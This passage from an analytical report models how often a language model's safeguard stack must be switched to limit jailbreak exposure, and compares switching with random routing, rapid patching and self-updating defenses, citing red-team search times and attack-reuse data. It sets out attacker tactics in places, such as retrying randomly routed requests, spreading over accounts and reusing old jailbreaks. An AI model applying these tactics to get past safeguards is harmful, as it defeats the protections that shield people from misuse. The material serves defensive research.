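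As with guessing a key, random routing gives little protection against an attacker who can try again. A jailbreak that works on one of four models succeeds after four tries on average. Adding a weak model can make the service easier to break. If a service chose with equal probability between AISI's two systems, an attacker could focus on the one that took 10 minutes to break. Half the queries would go to the other system, so the attack would take about 20 minutes, compared with seven hours if the service used only the stronger system.

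Routing could help more with long tasks. Suppose a cyberattack needs ten successful requests in a row, each request is routed at random to one of two models with equal probability, and the jailbreak works on only one of them. If a single block ends the task, the attacker has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing it. But if the attacker can resend each blocked request, the task takes 20 requests on average. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what the developer does after a block, such as pausing the conversation or restricting the account.

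A convincing test of rotation would compare a rotating stack with an equally strong fixed one and give attackers time to adapt. None of the red-teaming campaigns described here made that comparison. In AISI's repeated rounds against GPT-5.6, the defense changed and the attacker adapted, but OpenAI was repairing known weaknesses, not rotating among prepared configurations. The results therefore don't measure how much rotation alone would have delayed the attacker.

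### Inputs that remain unmeasured

Most of the missing data concern what happens after a switch. Published tests do not track individual jailbreaks across successive safeguard versions, including versions not trained against those jailbreaks. They also do not measure how long an attacker without special access needs to repair a broken jailbreak. An experiment could measure both by giving two similar teams the same working jailbreaks, then changing the safeguards for only one team.

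Defenders also don't know how many serious attackers there are, so they cannot convert expert hours into days. Developers can see suspicious queries on their own services, but some attackers use many accounts and others privately share what they find.

Published data on switching costs are incomplete. Developers report computing overhead, refusal rates and some testing effort, but not the full monetary cost of replacing a classifier or retraining a model's refusals. They could calculate that cost from their own records.

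The loss rate is the hardest input to estimate. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information it gives may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it. A defender would need to know how much harm an hour of access adds beyond what the attacker could do without it. For a rare catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, there are no past losses to average.

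## How often a language-model safeguard stack would need to be changed

A defender can calculate how often a safeguard stack would have to change under stated assumptions, even though some inputs are unmeasured. Suppose that attackers share every universal jailbreak as soon as one of them finds it, and that the developer never notices. Each jailbreak then works for every attacker until a switch happens to disable it. Suppose also that the time to find a jailbreak is exponentially distributed with rate $\mu$, so that its mean is $1/\mu$, and that a working jailbreak survives each switch with probability $\rho$.

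### The share of time exposed

Let $\tau$ be the switching interval and $x = \mu\tau$. In an interval that opens without a working jailbreak, attackers find one with probability $q = 1 - e^{-x}$. Let $u$ be the share of intervals that open with one. An interval ends with a working jailbreak if it opened with one or if attackers found one along the way, which has probability $u + (1-u)q$. A fraction $\rho$ of these jailbreaks survive the next switch, so in the long run $u = \rho\,[u + (1-u)q]$, which gives

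$$u = \frac{\rho q}{1-\rho(1-q)}.$$

An interval that opens with a working jailbreak is exposed from start to finish. In any other interval, the average clean time is $q/\mu$, or a share $q/x$ of the interval. The system is therefore exposed for a share of time equal to

$$u + (1-u)\left(1-\frac{q}{x}\right).$$

With an assumed mean search time of 40 hours and a switch every day, $x = 0.6$ and $q = 0.451$. If no jailbreak survives a switch, $u$ is zero and the system is exposed 25 percent of the time. If 80 percent survive, 64 percent of days start with a working jailbreak and the exposure rises to 73 percent. The next table gives the exposure for other assumed values.

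| Switching interval | No jailbreak survives | 50% survive | 80% survive | 95% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 3 hours | 4% | 10% | 25% | 59% |
| 1 day | 25% | 48% | 73% | 92% |
| 1 week | 77% | 88% | 95% | 99% |

With 80 percent survival, the developer has to switch about every three hours to match the 25 percent that daily switching would otherwise achieve.

Following a single jailbreak explains why. Switches do not delay an exponential search, so each clean spell lasts $1/\mu$ on average. Once attackers find a jailbreak, it lasts for the rest of that interval and then for another $\rho/(1-\rho)$ intervals on average. The exposed share is

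$$\frac{\text{lifetime}}{\text{lifetime} + 1/\mu}.$$

With daily switching, the rest of the interval averages 13 hours. At $\rho = 0.8$, the jailbreak then lasts four more days, for a total lifetime of 109 hours. The fraction 109/(109 + 40) is again 73 percent.

The system is exposed more of the time if attackers keep a stock of old jailbreaks and always have one to try after a switch. They then have a working jailbreak at the start of each interval with probability $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.8$, daily switching leaves the system exposed 85 percent of the time, and no schedule can reduce this below 80 percent.

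### Results for measured search times

An expert took 10 minutes to break one of the two systems that AISI compared and about seven hours to break the other. For Anthropic's production classifiers, the earlier estimate of 1,736 hours per high-risk vulnerability corresponds to 12 days for a hundred part-time searchers, or 72 days for one continuous search. The next table treats all these figures as calendar time, which assumes that someone is always searching in the 10-minute and seven-hour cases. The 40-hour row and both survival probabilities are also assumptions.

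| Mean search time | Exposed with daily switching, none survive | Exposed with daily switching, 80% survive | Interval for 25% exposure, none survive | Interval for 25% exposure, 80% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 99.9% | 6 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 7 hours | 72% | 94% | 4.2 hours | 31 minutes |
| 40 hours | 25% | 73% | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 12 days | 4% | 27% | 7 days | 21 hours |
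| 72 days | 0.7% | 6% | 44 days | 5 days |

The required interval between switches is proportional to the time it takes to find a jailbreak. A developer who makes jailbreaks take 40 times as long to find, roughly the difference between AISI's two systems, can switch one-fortieth as often for the same exposure.

In the long run, exposure depends on the time attackers need to replace a jailbreak, which may be much shorter than the first search. If the first search takes 12 days but each replacement takes ten hours (an assumed figure), daily switching eventually leaves the system exposed 62 percent of the time, even if every switch stops the old jailbreak from working.

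### From cheap changes to expensive ones

The online game Tensor Trust provides some evidence on how many attacks still work after an easy change to a defense. Each player writes instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, then tries to break into other players' accounts by submitting text. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 563,349 attack records from 2023 and 2024. The exact text that had beaten a defense worked 86 percent of the time before the player changed that defense and 36 percent afterwards. For close variants of the text, the rate fell from 52 to 22 percent, while the same variants did about as well as before against other players.

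In both cases, about 42 percent of the old success rate remained. Most of the changes only rewrote the instructions, so they resemble switching to a new system prompt. But the players could read the attack that had beaten them and test their repairs against it. A developer who changes a prompt on a schedule, without knowing of any attack, would presumably leave more jailbreaks working. The rates before and after the change also come from partly different attacks, and most of the accounts used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model.

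The survival probabilities in the next table are assumptions, and the changes are listed from least to most expensive. The last column gives the most that each change could cost, as a multiple of the cost of a new threshold, and still be no more expensive than new thresholds as a way to hold exposure at 25 percent.

| Change | Assumed survival | Interval if a search takes 7 hours | Interval if a search takes 12 days | Break-even cost |
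|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier threshold | 95% | 7 minutes | 5 hours | 1 |
| New system prompt | 80% | 31 minutes | 21 hours | 4 |
| Different classifier, tested in advance | 50% | 1.5 hours | 2.6 days | 13 |
| Retrained model and new classifiers | 10% | 3.6 hours | 6 days | 30 |

Retraining and retesting a model almost certainly costs more than 30 times as much as moving a threshold. A developer who wants to rotate safeguards should therefore look for cheap changes that alter which mistakes the safeguards make. Retraining makes sense mainly when it makes the next jailbreak take longer to find.

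The earlier limit on a worthwhile switching cost, $L/\mu$, shrinks when jailbreaks can survive a switch. At most a fraction $1-\rho$ of switches kill a working jailbreak, so switching pays only if

$$m < \frac{(1-\rho)L}{\mu}.$$

If an attacker's search takes seven hours and 80 percent of attacks survive a switch, switching is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.4 hours of losses. With a 12-day search and the same survival rate, the limit is 58 hours of losses.

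### An attacker who needs one answer

Some attackers need only a single answer. Evicting them after they get it is useless, as with the stolen customer database. Switching also cannot delay them if their search time is exponentially distributed, because time already spent searching does not bring them closer to success. If the search takes 12 days on average, they have a 92 percent chance of succeeding within 30 days, whether the developer switches every hour or never.

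A switch can delay these attackers only by making them lose progress. They might first have to get a request past the input classifier, then get the model to answer, and then get the answer past the output classifier. In the earlier example with four ten-hour stages, switching every 20 hours raised the average time to first success from 40 hours to 135. But a switch that replaces only one layer may leave most of the attacker's progress intact. If we assume that progress survives four out of five switches, switching every 20 hours raises the average to only 47 hours. Switching every ten hours raises it to 55, compared with 524 if every switch erases all progress.

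Many harmful projects need more than one answer but less than permanent access. Suppose a project needs 30 days of access in total. At 25 percent exposure it takes about 120 days, and at 73 percent about 41. Daily switching is far more effective if the project needs the same jailbreak to keep working for 30 days. A jailbreak with an 80 percent chance of surviving each switch has about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving 30 of them. This doesn't stop an attacker who can continue with a replacement jailbreak.

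### More searchers, automation and retries

Ten independent teams that each need 40 hours on average to find a jailbreak will together find one in four hours on average. If they share it, daily switching leaves the system exposed 83 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for one team, even if no jailbreak still works after a switch. To return to 25 percent, the developer has to switch every 2.4 hours, or every 18 minutes if a jailbreak has an 80 percent chance of surviving each switch. Keeping exposure the same with ten times as many searchers requires switching ten times as often.

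Counting accounts can overstate the number of searchers. One person with ten accounts searches faster only if limits on each account were slowing the search. Ten copies of the same automated attack may also keep trying similar prompts, so they gain less than ten teams with different ideas.

Automated search, such as AISI's technique for generating universal jailbreaks, can still shorten the calendar time from weeks to hours, because a program can run around the clock. For such attackers, money may be a better measure than hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

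A switch that stops a jailbreak from working makes the attacker pay this price again. If the defender switched daily and no jailbreak survived a switch, keeping access for a year would cost about $21,000 for the weakest model and more than $5 million for the two strongest. If 80 percent of jailbreaks survived each switch, the figures would fall to about $4,200 and $1 million. Switching might therefore drive away attackers who want to make a profit, as in FlipIt, but only if the language model is already expensive to break. Attackers who share jailbreaks can also split the cost.

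A test of whether old jailbreaks survive a change should try each one several times, because the success rate on a single try doesn't show how much retrying helps. In Tensor Trust, the old attack text still worked 36 percent of the time after a change. If every text had an independent 36 percent chance on each try, an attacker who tried five times would succeed with probability $1 - 0.64^5$, or 89 percent, and the change would offer little protection. If 36 percent of the texts always worked and the rest never did, retrying the same text would not help.

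### Choosing a safeguard at random for each request

The random routing discussed earlier may look like very fast switching, because it draws a new configuration for each request. Suppose a service has four configurations and the attacker has a jailbreak for one of them. The jailbreak works a quarter of the time on average, whether the service draws a configuration every day or for every request. But with daily draws, the attacker waits an average of three days for the weak configuration, while with a draw for every request, reaching it takes an average of only four tries.

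Scheduled switching works because an attack that fails against the current configuration keeps failing at least until the next switch. The exposure formula assumes this, so it does not describe random routing, even with the interval set to one second. If the service picks a configuration at random for each request, an attacker with a jailbreak for any of the four configurations can retry until a request reaches that one.

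Random routing can slow an attacker's search for a working prompt, because the attacker cannot tell whether a prompt failed because it is bad or because it was sent to a configuration it does not beat. The attacker can mostly solve this problem by sending each prompt eight times, since a prompt that beats one of the four configurations then has a 90 percent chance of getting through at least once. The search then takes up to eight times as many queries, which helps a developer who limits or monitors them.

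A service could instead assign each account to one configuration for a week. That would keep a single account from reaching another configuration by retrying, but an attacker with ten accounts would have a 94 percent chance of having at least one on the weak configuration.

Another weakness of rotating among a fixed set of configurations is that old jailbreaks work again when their configurations return. If four configurations each take 40 hours to break, attackers need 160 hours of searching on average to break all four, after which rotation gives no protection. The developer has to keep adding new configurations or repair the old ones before reusing them, and repairing them requires knowing that someone has broken them.

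### Patching after detection

A developer who detects jailbreaks can change the safeguards in response instead of on a schedule. Peng, Michael and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They gave defenses one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 similar examples for each kind, and the strongest defense used them to retrain a classifier that screens requests. This cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. Across both groups, attacks succeeded an average of 1.3 percent of the time with the extra examples and 12 percent without them.

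These reductions would correspond to survival probabilities of less than 0.5 percent for the same attacks and 7 percent for variants, far lower than an uninformed change would probably achieve. The experiment assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single output can do serious harm.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that updates a small classifier sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. After staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, the system writes about 4,000 training examples, checks them and retrains the classifier. It releases the new version only if the classifier does well on the new threat without losing much accuracy on old ones. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of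 human work. Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours to do this by hand. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language for which its models wrote poor training data.

The lifetime formula lets us compare patching directly with scheduled switching. If patching always works and takes $d$ hours from the moment attackers find a jailbreak, the system is exposed for a fraction $d/(d+1/\mu)$ of the time. The next table takes its patch times from Ming and colleagues, but its search times, detection delays and survival probabilities are assumptions.

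| Defense | Exposed if a search takes 40 hours | Exposed if a search takes 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate detection, patch in 16 hours | 29% | 5% |
| Immediate detection, patch in 24 hours | 38% | 8% |
| Immediate detection, patch by hand in 90 hours | 69% | 24% |
| Detection after a week, patch in 24 hours | 83% | 40% |
| Daily switching, none survive | 25% | 4% |
| Daily switching, 80% survive | 73% | 27% |
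| Weekly switching, none survive | 77% | 24% |

If the developer detects jailbreaks immediately and an attacker's search takes 40 hours, patching within 24 hours works better than switching daily unless fewer than about 31 percent of jailbreaks survive each switch. But if 80 percent survive, daily switching works better once the developer takes more than about three and a half days to notice a jailbreak.

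Even a patch made within 24 hours may come after an attack has spread. In the game Tensor Trust, players could read the attacks made on them, and within a week they reused 10 percent of the successful attacks against other players. Chen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the reuse over two weeks happened on the first day. Attackers who trade jailbreaks privately may copy them at a different rate, but a developer who publishes the full text of a working attack before patching it gives others a chance to use it.

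### Defenses that update themselves

The rule-writing defense in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* faced four kinds of attack in batches of 20. After the first batch, the attacks' success rate fell to nearly zero for all four kinds. The defense needed about three times as many model calls, and learning the rules raised the share of harmless test requests it refused from 3.6 to 9.6 percent.

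In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using automated attackers that revised their prompts after each response. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a similar rule-writing defense cut one attack's success rate from 98 to 17.8 percent and another's from 50 to 7.8 percent. In a separate run of 100 harmful tasks, the first attack still succeeded on ten, but it needed a median of 11.5 rounds instead of 3. Assuming one minute per round, that is about 12 minutes, although breaking one task is easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

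Le and colleagues also compared a defense that kept learning with one that stopped, using another model, GLM-5.2. The attacker succeeded on 23.4 percent of tasks with no defense, 13.4 percent when the defense's rules were frozen after the first 100 tasks, and 9.4 percent when the defense kept adding rules. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rules learned in the first 100 tasks. Each change was a response to a successful attack, so the experiment supports patching more than switching on a timer.

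Updates can also leave temporary gaps. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a defense against malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads, an attacker who could see the rules had five attempts to rewrite each blocked attack. Of 113 attacks, 50 could not get past the rules because they had to contain text that the rules matched. Some of the others got through until the next update closed the gap. *CAITLYN* also requires a human expert to check any rule before it goes to other users. This guards against an attacker who submits a harmful rule, but makes those users wait longer for protection.

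*GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreaks at an interval the user chooses, such as a week or a month, and adds them to its reference material. If attackers took an average of 12 days to find a new jailbreak, a system would be exposed 24 percent of the time with weekly updates and 63 percent with monthly ones, even if every update blocked every known jailbreak. In practice, exposure would be higher because attackers may use a jailbreak long before anyone publishes it.

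### When a schedule is worth having

Scheduled switching is most useful against jailbreaks that the developer never detects, because it cannot patch them. Suppose attackers find a jailbreak every 12 days of searching on average, and the developer detects and quickly patches half of them, so that an undetected one appears every 24 days of searching on average. Without scheduled changes, an undetected jailbreak keeps working indefinitely. If the developer switches every week to a different classifier that blocks half of all jailbreaks, the system is exposed to undetected ones 31 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if it switches monthly. All these inputs are assumptions, but they are within the range of the published search times.

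For this to work, the developer needs a supply of classifiers that are equally strong, make different mistakes and have already passed their tests. The harm must also depend on continued access, as it does when an attacker spends weeks asking for help with a complicated project. Monitoring may miss such an attacker if they send few requests and spread them over several accounts.

Switching on a schedule is hardest to justify when skilled attackers can replace a jailbreak within hours. If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours and each one has an 80 percent chance of surviving a switch, the developer would have to switch every 31 minutes to limit exposure to a quarter of the time. No developer could fully test a new configuration that often. The switches would also hardly hinder an attacker who needs only one answer.

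Developers could instead put the effort of switching into making jailbreaks harder to find, which also slows an attacker who needs only one answer, or into detecting jailbreaks sooner. Attackers may also respond to frequent switching by moving to another model. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and a developer cannot switch the safeguards on copies already downloaded.
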